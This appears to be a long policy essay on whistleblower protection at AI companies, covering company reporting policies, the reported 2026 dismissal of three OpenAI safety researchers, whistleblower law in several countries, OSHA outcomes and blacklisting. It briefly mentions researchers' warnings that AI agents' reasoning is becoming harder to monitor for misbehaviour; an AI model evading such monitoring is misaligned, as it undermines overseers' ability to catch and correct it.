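A company also has to enforce its access rules against everyone, including people who have complained. Safety researchers often work with a model before it has all its safeguards, so they may have more to leak than most of their colleagues. If a company could not dismiss anyone who had raised a concern, an employee who expected to be investigated could file a safety report first. American whistleblower law addresses this problem by letting an employer defend a dismissal made on other grounds.

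The companies also argue that internal reporting is faster. When the engineer in San Francisco noticed that a sandbox could reach the internet, a colleague could have closed the connection that afternoon, while a regulator would first have had to learn how the company tests its models. In its policy, OpenAI (2026) advises staff that safety concerns are often best raised in ordinary discussions about research and launches, because resolving them can be "a high context endeavor".

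Most whistleblowers report internally first. According to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), from Koch's AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), 75 per cent of successful cases at the SEC in 2021 involved people who had done so. AIWI also warns that such people account for 95 per cent of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented. The second figure is less damning than it looks, because an employer can hardly punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. But an employee who follows her company's advice to report internally still takes a risk that she could largely avoid by writing to the SEC anonymously.

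The case for secrecy is much stronger for model weights and security flaws than for facts that would merely embarrass the company. In July 2025, for example, insiders at xAI leaked documents to Business Insider about a project that had asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations to train Grok. The insiders were worried about what xAI might do with their likenesses, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025). The story seems unlikely to have helped hackers.

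### What the three companies promise

OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, and replaced the three-page original with a thirteen-page version in January 2026. Anthropic's published policy, from December 2025, covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic posted an update to it in March 2026.

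Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own in late 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), and its staff relied on Google's Code of Conduct and internal policies. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, also surveyed the companies. Much of what outsiders know about Google DeepMind's procedures comes from the company's answers to that survey, in *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

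| | OpenAI | Anthropic (breaches of its scaling policy) | Google DeepMind (its own survey answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports? | Compliance staff, through a hotline or directly. For misconduct, also managers, HR and lawyers | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer | The board, compliance, legal or HR staff, or an outside body |
| Can an employee stay anonymous? | Yes, and the company can put questions to her through the hotline | Yes, through an outside supplier's software | Yes, with technical safeguards |
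| Does an independent person decide? | No. Compliance reviews safety concerns and may pass them to executives or a board committee | No. The officer is a company executive | Investigators can act without management's approval |
| Does the company say it protects outside reports? | Yes, to government bodies | Yes, in its survey answer | Yes |

The hotline's anonymity seems technically sound. OpenAI tells staff that it cannot access data that would identify anonymous users. As with SB 53's channel, though, anonymity offers little protection if few people knew the reported fact. An employee who gives her name has firmer protection in Europe, where OpenAI promises not to reveal her identity without her consent unless the law requires it. Elsewhere, it promises only to limit sharing to people who need to know.

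None of the three companies clearly gives the decision about a report to someone outside the company. At OpenAI, an investigator looking into misconduct reports the findings to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome". For safety concerns, Compliance instead checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and the policy states that this is not a formal investigation. If an employee complained that an executive had cancelled a month of biological tests, Compliance could close the matter without asking whether cancelling them was safe, as long as the executive had the authority to cancel them and knew what they were for.

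Under the new policy, OpenAI also aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. In some cases, including retaliation, it may check on the employee again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) welcomes these commitments and calls the policy the most comprehensive at any leading AI company. But the commitments appear in the policy's section on misconduct. The section on safety concerns has no deadline, and there OpenAI promises only to tell the employee when the review is over. AIWI also notes that the policy does not mention appeals or the monthly updates that SB 53 requires.

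Google DeepMind claimed the best deadlines of any company. It told the Future of Life Institute that it acknowledges reports within seven days and finishes handling them within 90, and that a whistleblower can go to the board or a regulator if it misses a deadline. But the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google no marks for prompt acknowledgement and two out of ten for timely feedback, probably because the graders found nothing public to support the claims. It also gave every company zero for appeals.

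OpenAI is clearest about reporting outside the company. Under its policy, staff are "always free" to go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first. The authorities it lists, which include the SEC, Congress and the California Attorney General, are all government bodies. In the survey, OpenAI chose an answer that would mean its policy also protects disclosures to journalists and civil-society groups, but added a note that the policy specifically protects reports to government agencies. The policy also lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct. A researcher who shares test results with an outside evaluator may therefore be doing her job or committing misconduct, depending on what the company has authorised.

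An employee may also be unable to enforce these promises. AIWI warns that an internal policy creates legal rights only if it says so and the employment contract does not take them away. California courts have sometimes treated an employer's written policies as part of the contract, but usually not when the employee has signed an at-will agreement. If OpenAI dismissed someone in breach of its own policy, she would probably have to rely on the statutes.

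### The dismissal of Balesni, Korbak and Wang

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around 1 October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that day that the company had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said in a statement, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It did not identify the organisation or the information.

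Two of the three had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had let two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack, and Korbak was their main technical contact at OpenAI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, revealed in an August report how large the attack had been.

Korbak says OpenAI told him in a meeting that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. By his account, which The Indian Express (2026) reproduces, the company didn't tell him what he had said or when, and gave him nothing in writing. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job." He had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning, which is one of the best ways to catch them misbehaving. He believes OpenAI fired him for those warnings.

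According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers say he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

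Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's inbox. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports her explanation that she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told an executive.

Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that on 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and its safety bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee and the internal Safety Advisory Group. They wrote that they had worked within the norms of the time and had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also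 denied being the source of a leak to The Information about new OpenAI models that would be harder to monitor. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers keep talking openly with researchers outside the company. They also said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

In an internal memo, which OpenAI says it circulated on 7 October, an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI said publicly on 9 October that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It declined to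 give details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. METR declined to comment.

Neither side has published evidence that settles the matter. The public doesn't know what information OpenAI thinks the researchers mishandled, what instructions Korbak had on sharing material with METR, or whether colleagues who did similar things kept their jobs. Evidence that he ignored an instruction would make the company's case much stronger, while his account would be much more credible if he had no clear instructions or if others had shared as much without complaint. Both accounts could also be partly true, because a researcher can break a data rule and still lose his job mainly for annoying his managers.

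On the day of the first reports, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, promised to send OpenAI "a demand for transparency". No lawsuit or agency complaint by any of the three had become public by mid-October. That means little so soon after a dismissal, since California generally allows three years to sue under section 1102.5.

Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to work less with METR, but the company has not given up on outside evaluation. On 19 November the blogger Zvi mentioned its "new somewhat embedded evaluators", which suggests he doubted how embedded they were.

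### Aschenbrenner, a safety executive and Coxon

OpenAI had dismissed a safety researcher over an alleged leak before, in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, after an internal investigation. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that nobody outside knew what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had sent board members a memo criticising the company's security, and that the "leak" was a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for comments. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. As with Korbak, the dispute is over how much a safety researcher may share with outsiders.

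OpenAI dismissed a senior executive in January 2026, after she had opposed a product launch. The company accused her of discrimination, which she denies. A court would look at the evidence for the accusation and at whether OpenAI began to take it seriously only after she objected to the launch. Her case does not depend on what counts as confidential.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, before he spoke out. The next month he told the New York City Council that AI companies were "being extremely reckless given the stakes", according to AFP's *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026). He had not accused Anthropic of breaking its own safety rules, so an internal investigation would have had little to look into.

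Reports about his shares seem to conflict. Some say he left before his equity vested, while Zvi reported in November that he had pledged to donate his equity. The pledge probably concerns the OpenAI shares he still held, since none of his Anthropic shares had vested. There is no evidence that Anthropic took away anything he had already earned.

### Which laws cover a conversation with an evaluator

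Most American whistleblower laws protect only reports to people on a fixed list. Dodd-Frank, California's two laws and New York's general law do not list third-party evaluators such as METR, which are neither managers nor regulators. The California laws protect reports to some colleagues, but an evaluator's staff work for another organisation, so they are not colleagues in the ordinary sense, even if the developer gives them office space and access to its systems.

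Sarbanes-Oxley offers a slightly better argument. It protects reports to a person "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate misconduct. A lawyer could argue that this covers an evaluator the company has brought in to examine an incident. The argument would be new, and METR's independence would count against it. It would also not help at OpenAI, which is not yet listed. The federal bill now before Congress does not mention evaluators as recipients of reports either.

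Employees also risk trade secret claims, because the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not cover disclosures to evaluators. An employee who gave an evaluator more information than the company had authorised could therefore be sued as well as dismissed.

In the European Union, a company may appoint an outside body to run its internal reporting channel, so a report to an evaluator would count as internal if the company had appointed the evaluator for that purpose. Otherwise, an employee might have better protection for calling a newspaper than for calling METR, although METR would be far more likely to keep the details secret. This is because the Directive protects some disclosures to the public, and a private message to an evaluator is not public.

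British law deals with this best. Under section 43C of the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker who tells someone outside the company through a procedure her employer has authorised counts as having told her employer. A Google DeepMind researcher in London whose job included briefing an evaluator could rely on this rule if she followed the agreed procedure when reporting a danger. If she went beyond that procedure, she would have to meet the stricter conditions that apply to disclosures to newspapers.

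Under the British rule, Korbak and OpenAI could still dispute whether he stayed within his authority. In California he might have a stronger claim based on the warnings he gave inside the company. SB 53 probably covers him as a safety researcher, and it protects qualifying warnings given to a manager. He would have to show that his warnings concerned a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, which may be difficult if they were about a general trend towards models that are harder to monitor. If they qualified and contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway, and could no longer keep the details private.

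### A company judging its own critics

With internal reporting, a company judges people who may be accusing its own leaders. An executive who wants to launch a model next month has an interest in deciding that a safety complaint is mistaken, or that the person making it can't be trusted. Compliance staff work for the same company and may hold shares whose value depends on the launch. AIWI relays the National Whistleblower Center's warning that company lawyers who receive a complaint must act in the company's interest, not the whistleblower's.

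Confidentiality rules add to the problem because they are broad. Researchers at an AI lab share documents all day, sometimes with outsiders, and many have probably sent something they shouldn't have. A company that wanted to get rid of a critic could search her messages until it found a breach. The breach would be real, and outsiders could not easily tell that the company had overlooked similar breaches by other employees.

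Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that this is how self-regulation works in practice. They write that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators, "then reportedly fired people for allegedly sharing information ...". They also point out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. All three support whistleblowers, and they take the researchers' side on facts that remain in dispute. Their point about the delay is still fair, because it gives outsiders a reason not to take the company's word.

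The companies can reasonably reply that every employer investigates its own staff, and that none could keep its secrets if it were unable to dismiss people for mishandling them. OpenAI cannot easily publish its evidence against three named people without exposing the secrets in question or further damaging those people's reputations. It also needs safety researchers, who are scarce and can work for a competitor, so firing good ones on a pretext would hurt the company. OpenAI says it championed these three and is "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith.

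This reply justifies an investigation, and perhaps quick action if the company thinks somebody is leaking, but it does not explain why the company should also make the final decision. A board committee of non-employees, or an outside arbitrator bound to secrecy, could review the evidence against Korbak without publishing it. OpenAI's policy gives dismissed employees no right to request such a review, so they would have to sue to get an independent decision.

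## Whether protection works in practice

Workers in other industries have relied on American whistleblower laws for decades, and most of those who complained to the government under Sarbanes-Oxley lost. There is much less evidence from AI companies, because their staff have brought few public cases and California's AI law is less than a year old.

### How often whistleblowers suffer

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covers all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. According to Fulcrum Inquiry (2007), describing an early version of the research, in 82 per cent of cases with an identified employee whistleblower, that person "alleged" that they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

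The sample contains only frauds that became public. It excludes an engineer who raised a problem privately with her manager and got it fixed, or an employee who tipped off the SEC anonymously and kept her job. The percentage also counts allegations, whether or not a court upheld them, and it rests on few people, because journalists and industry regulators exposed many of the frauds. It is a reasonable guide to what may happen to somebody who publicly exposes a huge fraud, but a poor one to what happens after an ordinary complaint.

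Surveys of ordinary workers include people whose complaints never became a scandal. The Institute of Business Ethics' *Bullying and sexual harassment go unreported as employees fear retaliation* covers a 2024 survey of 12,000 employees in 16 countries. About a quarter knew of misconduct at work, according to HRHQ's *Workplace whistleblowers have experienced retaliation*. Of those, 64 per cent raised it, and 46 per cent of those who did said they suffered retaliation or some other personal disadvantage. That would be nearly 900 of roughly 1,900 people. Jaeger gives the same rate for the 2020 and 2023 surveys by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American association.

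Both surveys rely on the respondents' own judgement. Someone who misses a promotion after complaining may wrongly blame the complaint, which would make the rate too high. But a survey of employees may miss people who lost their jobs and haven't found another, which would make it too low. Nobody knows which error is larger. The surveys also cover bullying and harassment, and neither gives a separate figure for AI companies.

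Most people who raise a concern do so inside the company, so the results still cast doubt on the view that companies can protect whistleblowers through their own procedures. In the 2024 survey, 34 per cent of employees named fear for their job as a deterrent, and the same share named doubt that the company would act. An anonymous hotline might reduce the fear, but it would not persuade employees that the company will act.

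The surveys also don't show that European law prevents retaliation. The retaliation rate was 41 per cent in Ireland, which has the Directive and a broad national law, and 29 per cent in Britain, which never adopted the Directive, according to Portfolio Adviser's *Employees ‘fear retaliation’ as workplace bullying and sexual harassment goes unreported*. The British figure comes from a sample of 753, of whom perhaps 120 had raised a concern, so the gap may be partly due to chance. Terracol (2026), who leads Transparency International's work on whistleblowers, writes that many people still face retaliation despite better laws, and that laws fail without enforcement.

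### What happens to complaints at the Labor Department

Under Sarbanes-Oxley and more than 20 other federal laws, an employee complains first to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor. Moberly's 2007 study, *Unfulfilled Expectations*, examined every decision the department made on complaints filed and resolved in the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley. OSHA found for the employee in 13 of the 361 complaints it resolved, or 3.6 per cent. Employees who took their cases on to the department's judges won 6 out of 93. The department's review board then overturned three of those six wins, according to Accounting Today's *SOX whistleblowers open to retaliation*.

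Moberly included every case, so his sample isn't biased towards famous ones. But the law was new, and many employees were testing its limits. OSHA rejected about two-thirds of the cases on legal grounds, without deciding whether the employer had punished the employee for reporting. A third of the employees who lost before the judges had missed the deadline, which was then 90 days.

Congress and the courts have since removed some of these obstacles. The deadline is now 180 days, and the law clearly covers many subsidiaries and contractors that the department's judges used to exclude. Employees might therefore be expected to do better, but OSHA's figures for the fiscal years 2018 to 2023, the latest it has broken down by law, show no sign of it:

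| Outcome of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints at OSHA | 2018–2023 | 2023 alone |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the employee | 9 | 2 |
| The two sides settled | 156 | 17 |
| OSHA dismissed the complaint | 466 | 73 |
| The employee moved the case to federal court | 89 | 12 |
| The employee withdrew | 83 | 10 |
| Total | 803 | 114 |

Employees won 1.9 per cent of the 475 complaints that OSHA either upheld or dismissed. This rate makes the law look weaker than it is, because employers have good reason to settle the cases they expect to lose. If settlements count as successes, about one complaint in five succeeded. But a settlement might be two years' pay or only a neutral reference, and the figures don't distinguish between them. They also exclude anything employees won after moving to federal court.

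Employers' lawyers told the Center for Public Integrity (2010) that most complaints fail because they are weak. At that point the department had upheld 25 Sarbanes-Oxley claims and rejected 1,066. Some complaints surely are weak, but OSHA was not investigating well enough to know how many. The department's inspector general checked a year of whistleblower investigations ending in October 2009 and found that investigators had skipped at least one essential step in about 80 per cent of them, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program*.

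These results count against relying on existing federal law, but they also raise doubts about the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would send AI employees to the same department under the procedures of an aviation safety law. OSHA completed 484 complaints under that law between 2018 and 2023. It found for the employee in 13, and another 81 were settled. Even with the bill's wider protection, employees would have to bring their complaints to an agency that rarely upholds them.

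### How long a decision takes

In 2018 OSHA took an average of 272 days to decide a whistleblower complaint, although its rules allowed 90, according to Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers. OSHA has since reduced its backlog, and its 2027 budget request puts the average age of an open investigation at 151 days in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 187 the year before. An employee can expect to wait longer than 151 days for a decision, because that average covers only unfinished investigations.

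The agency's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025. That year it took on 3,352 new cases and completed 3,245. The budget request proposes moving 38 of the whistleblower posts to a new Office of Civil Rights, which would take over enforcement of every whistleblower law except the one on workplace safety. Specialist staff there might handle Sarbanes-Oxley complaints faster, or the move might delay them. Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, written for employers, calls the practical effect unknown.

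Appeals can add years to a case. UBS dismissed Trevor Murray in 2012, and he won in the Supreme Court in 2024. In 2025 the appeals court threw out his jury verdict again, leaving him facing a possible new trial. This time it ruled that the trial judge had been wrong to tell jurors that it was enough if his report "tended to affect" the decision to dismiss him.

An employee who relies on Dodd-Frank doesn't have to go through OSHA, but she has to go to court herself. *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, reviewed four agencies that take tips from the public. Only OSHA reported providing relief for retaliation. The SEC can punish a company for retaliating, but it doesn't give the employee her job back.

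### Orders to take an employee back

OSHA rarely orders a company to take an employee back while the case continues. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, it must first find reasonable cause to believe the employee. The table lists nine such findings in six years, so at most nine complaints could have led to an order. OSHA's published outcomes do not show how many did, or how many companies obeyed.

In October 2022, OSHA ordered ExxonMobil to reinstate two employees. The company had dismissed them because it suspected them of leaking information to *The Wall Street Journal*, according to EHS Daily Advisor. The case is encouraging for AI researchers whose employers accuse them of leaking, although an order is only useful if the company complies.

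Two early cases show how a company can resist reinstating a whistleblower. In 2004 David Welch, the finance chief of a small Virginia bank, became the first person to win a Sarbanes-Oxley case before a Labor Department judge, who ordered the bank to reinstate him. The bank refused, a federal court declined to enforce the order, and the department's review board eventually ruled against him. In *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies* (2006), the federal appeals court in New York cancelled an injunction enforcing an OSHA reinstatement order. Two of the three judges voted to cancel it, but for different reasons, so the case did not settle whether courts can enforce these orders.

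An AI company would have another reason to resist reinstating a safety researcher, because she might regain access to unreleased models. Paying her without letting her return to work would meet that objection. A British interim relief order has this effect when the employer refuses to take the employee back.

Speed matters because retaliation is often quick. In one older survey, 72 per cent of the employees who said they had suffered retaliation said it came within three weeks of their report, according to National Law Review's *Ethics Survey Underscores Challenges that Corporate Whistleblowers Face*. People may be more likely to blame a report for something that happens soon afterwards, so the true share could be lower. But even if the company waited six months to retaliate, the employee would be without pay for much longer than three weeks before OSHA reached a decision.

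### When the employee really did break a rule

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco emails her manager on 3 March to say that the company has skipped tests promised in its published safety framework. The next day he asks the security team to search her messages. They find that in January she sent a confidential test report to her personal email to read at home. Company policy forbids this, and she admits doing it. On 2 April the company dismisses her for the breach.

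Lawyers call this a mixed-motive case because the employer may have had both a lawful and an unlawful reason. Under California's section 1102.5, she first has to show that her email was a protected disclosure, which should be easy because it reported a breach of the published framework.

She must then show that the email contributed to her dismissal, but she doesn't have to prove that the company's stated reason was false. The timing helps her because California already has the 90-day presumption of retaliation that Gitau and colleagues want Congress to adopt. The search is even better evidence, since the company would probably never have found the January email if she had not complained.

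The company must now prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her for the January email even if she had never complained. The written policy and her admission show only that it was entitled to dismiss her. To show that it would have done so, the company needs evidence of how it treated other people.

Suppose the company's records show that 12 employees sent confidential files to their personal accounts over the past two years. If the company warned ten of them and dismissed only the two who had passed the files to a competitor, the researcher should win. If it dismissed all 12, the company should win, even if her manager was glad to see her go.

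The standard of proof can decide a case that falls between these two. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the company would have dismissed her for the breach alone. If she had to prove that she would have kept her job had she not made the report, she would lose. Under the California rule she would win, because the company would have to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, which requires much more certainty than 60 per cent. In London, she would lose an unfair-dismissal claim based on her disclosure if the tribunal decided that the breach was the main reason for her dismissal.

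All this depends on her getting the records. If her employer were listed and she brought the claim under Sarbanes-Oxley, OSHA would ask the company for a written statement, let her reply and perhaps interview witnesses. She could not force the company to hand over its disciplinary files until the case reached a judge. That may help explain a gap in Moberly's results. When OSHA considered whether a report had contributed to the employer's action, employees won 10.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.6 per cent before the department's judges, although the second figure rests on very few cases. Moberly attributes the gap to OSHA misapplying the burden of proof, partly because of its regulations and tight budget.

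The dispute over Korbak's dismissal would probably depend on similar records, if it ever reached a court.

### How blacklisting can work without an agreement

An employee who wins her case may still find that nobody in the industry will hire her. This can happen without any agreement between companies. A hiring manager at one AI lab may call a friend at her old one, who says she is brilliant but "not easy to manage", and the application goes no further. Her old employer may officially confirm only her job title and dates of employment, but a private call gets around that policy.

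Shared investors can have the same effect. Nvidia, for example, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. There is no sign that it has discouraged any of them from hiring a whistleblower, but a start-up founder who hopes to raise money from the same few investors may decide not to risk hiring one. A small safety organisation that depends on a lab for access to its models may also hesitate to hire someone the lab has just dismissed.

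All of this does more damage in an industry with few employers. An accountant whom five firms consider a risk can apply to hundreds of others. But perhaps half a dozen companies train the most advanced AI models, and a specialist in testing them for dangerous abilities may find that her skills are worth much less elsewhere. Those companies can shut her out without coordinating if each decides separately that she is a risk.

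ProMarket's summary of research by Dyck and colleagues describes whistleblowers whose friends and coworkers shun them and who face personal attacks that could hurt their chances of finding work. The research was about corporate fraud, but a safety researcher who accused her employer of recklessness might well be treated the same way.

Rejections alone prove little. If companies hire one applicant in 50, an ordinary candidate who applies for ten jobs has about an 82 per cent chance of being rejected for all of them. A candidate who used to get offers from half her applications would be rejected ten times in a row by chance only about once in a thousand times. A sought-after researcher therefore has better evidence than a junior one, but a company can still answer that it feared she would leak its secrets, or that another candidate was better. She may not have enough evidence to sue without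 knowing about the telephone call, which she is unlikely to learn about unless she sues.

### The laws against blacklisting

Section 1050 of California's Labor Code has for decades made it a crime for an employer to use a misrepresentation to prevent, or try to prevent, a former employee from getting another job. Section 1052 extends liability to anyone who knowingly lets an agent do this or fails to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Under section 1054, the former employee can sue for three times her losses. If a false reference kept her from getting a job paying $400,000 a year and she was out of work for six months, she could claim $600,000.

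The word "misrepresentation" greatly limits section 1050. Section 1053 allows an employer to truthfully explain why somebody left if a prospective employer asks. If the employer volunteers the information, or uses a hidden signal to convey more than its words do, that counts as initial evidence of a violation. A manager who calls a competitor unprompted to warn it about a whistleblower therefore takes a legal risk, even if everything he says is true. But if the competitor calls him and he says only that he would not hire her again, he has probably not broken section 1050.

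Such a remark could still be unlawful retaliation if he made it because of her report. Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley forbids discrimination as well as dismissal, and the Labor Department applies it to former employees. Courts disagree about whether the False Claims Act protects former employees. A federal appeals court in Denver decided in 2018 that the Act covers only retaliation during employment. One in Cincinnati decided in 2021 that it also covers retaliation afterward, in a case brought by a doctor who said a hospital had blacklisted him. Grassley's bill would avoid this dispute because it protects former employees and, like the European Directive, expressly bans blacklisting.

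If companies agreed not to hire someone, they might also break antitrust law. In 2010 the Justice Department accused Google, Apple and four other technology companies of promising not to approach one another's staff, and the companies settled. Those agreements were meant to keep staff, and the government had documents to prove them, whereas an unspoken reluctance to hire someone would not be an agreement.

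### Suing a company that never hired her

A whistleblower may know only that another company rejected her, and have no evidence that her old employer said anything to it. Whether she can sue that company depends on whether the law treats a job applicant as an employee.

A landfill manager at a uranium plant in Kentucky reported environmental violations. A new contractor later took over the work and gave his job to someone else. In *Vander Boegh v. EnergySolutions* (2014), a federal appeals court ruled that he could not sue the contractor under several federal whistleblower laws, including the False Claims Act, because they protected employees and he had only been an applicant. The Labor Department's rules for Sarbanes-Oxley cover applicants, but a court might decide that the statute does not.

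California gives job applicants more protection. Section 98.6 of its Labor Code forbids an employer to reject an applicant because she used her rights under the chapter that contains section 1102.5. A researcher who had told OpenAI that it was breaking the law could therefore sue another Californian company that rejected her for doing so. SB 53's whistleblower rules are in a separate chapter, so if she had reported a danger but no lawbreaking, the company could argue that section 98.6 did not apply. In Britain, she would generally have no claim as an applicant.

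Even in California, she would have to show that the company knew about her report and rejected her because of it. The wide newspaper coverage of her resignation makes the company's knowledge easier to prove, but it also lets the company argue that it rejected her over her interviews, which the law probably did not protect, rather than her original report.

### What the evidence from AI companies amounts to

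There is very little documented evidence of blacklisting at AI companies. No court or regulator appears to have found that an AI developer blacklisted a whistleblower, and no list of names or incriminating messages has become public. The available evidence mostly shows that people fear retaliation, as some signatories of the Right to Warn letter wrote. This fear is evidence that the threat discourages people from speaking, whether or not companies would carry it out.

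The lack of proof is weak evidence against blacklisting, which can go on for years without its victims seeing any trace of it. In 2009 Britain's Information Commissioner seized the files of a private firm that had kept records on 3,213 construction workers, some of whom had complained about safety. More than 40 building companies had used the firm. Workers had suspected blacklisting for years but couldn't prove it until the files were seized.

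Several well-known critics of AI companies found new work after leaving them. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling advanced AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within two weeks. Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, a leader of its AI ethics team, in February 2021 after accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company. Hugging Face hired her later that year. Kokotajlo now runs a non-profit that forecasts the development of AI, and Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that attracted more than $1 billion.

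These four people show that critics of AI companies can remain employable. Labs compete fiercely for researchers, and a company may be glad to hire someone who has embarrassed a competitor. But all four were already prominent or became so through their criticism, and two created their own jobs, so their success is little evidence of whether an AI lab would have hired them. A junior engineer whose name never reached the newspapers would have fewer offers, and nobody would notice if she left the industry. Someone like Coxon, who has criticised AI companies in general, may also find it harder to move to a competitor than someone who has criticised only one.

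## What changes when an employee has dependants

An engineer who lives alone may get through a year without work on her savings. In the same year, an engineer who supports a partner and two children could see her family lose its home, health insurance or right to stay in the country. Compensation under whistleblower laws mostly goes to the employee, and usually at the end of her case, but her family faces costs from the month she loses her job.

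In the first weeks after a whistleblower in the United States loses her job, her household depends mainly on laws not written for whistleblowers, such as those on unemployment benefits, health insurance and visas. Some of these laws give less to an employee dismissed for misconduct, and a company that dismisses a whistleblower often says she broke its rules.

### Unemployment benefits and the misconduct exclusion

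California pays unemployed workers at most $450 a week, normally for up to 26 weeks, after an unpaid first week. An engineer on the median pay that Gitau and colleagues cite for Anthropic, half of it in equity, earns about $5,400 a week in cash, so benefits would replace about 8 per cent of that. California pays the same whether or not she has children. Massachusetts adds $25 a week for each dependent child, which would make little difference.

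The state pays no unemployment benefits to someone dismissed for misconduct, but it defines misconduct fairly narrowly, as deliberate or reckless disregard of the employer's interests. An honest mistake does not count. In *Amador v. Unemployment Insurance Appeals Board* (1984), a hospital dismissed a laboratory technician who refused to cut tissue samples from organs because she believed she lacked the training to do it safely. The California Supreme Court held that her refusal was not misconduct, because she acted in good faith and had reason to fear for patients.

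A safety researcher who refused to approve a dangerous model could rely on that ruling, but one who knowingly sent confidential test results to an outsider would find it harder to do so. If the state denied her benefits, she could appeal to a judge, but she would not receive them while she waited. An employee who resigns over safety must show that she had a compelling reason to leave and that she first tried to solve the problem.

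### Health insurance after a dismissal

A federal law, COBRA, lets most employees stay on their company's health plan after losing a job, usually for up to 18 months. The plan can charge them up to 102 per cent of the full premium, including the part the employer used to pay. Employers' family plans cost an average of $26,993 in 2025, according to KFF, a health research organisation. At that price, a family would pay about $2,300 a month under COBRA.

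The family has at least 60 days to decide whether to keep the plan, and cover is backdated to the day the old cover ended. A healthy family can therefore wait, and pay the missed premiums only if somebody falls ill. The employee's spouse and each child can choose separately, so a family short of money could keep the plan only for a child who needs treatment. An unmarried partner has no such right under the federal law.

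An employee dismissed for "gross misconduct" loses her COBRA rights, and so do her spouse and children. The statute does not define the term. Courts usually require something worse than an ordinary breach of policy, but a company that accused a researcher of leaking secrets might argue that her conduct qualified. Even if a court later rejected that argument, her child could need medical care before the ruling.

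The family could instead join the partner's workplace plan, if there is one, or buy insurance on California's public marketplace. Medi-Cal, the state's programme for people on low incomes, may cover a household with almost no income, though its rules are stricter for adults on temporary visas. A 2025 federal law also ends marketplace subsidies for most people on such visas from January 2027. A family in London or Paris would have much less to worry about, because public health care there continues after a job ends.

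### Sixty days to find a new sponsor

Many engineers in the United States hold an H-1B visa, which lets them work for a particular employer. Their spouses and children hold H-4 status, which depends on the H-1B. When the job ends, the family can normally stay for up to 60 days or until its authorised stay runs out, whichever is sooner. Shen (2026), in *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, explains that this grace period does not itself allow the engineer to work, but she may be able to start a new job as soon as another employer files a petition for her.

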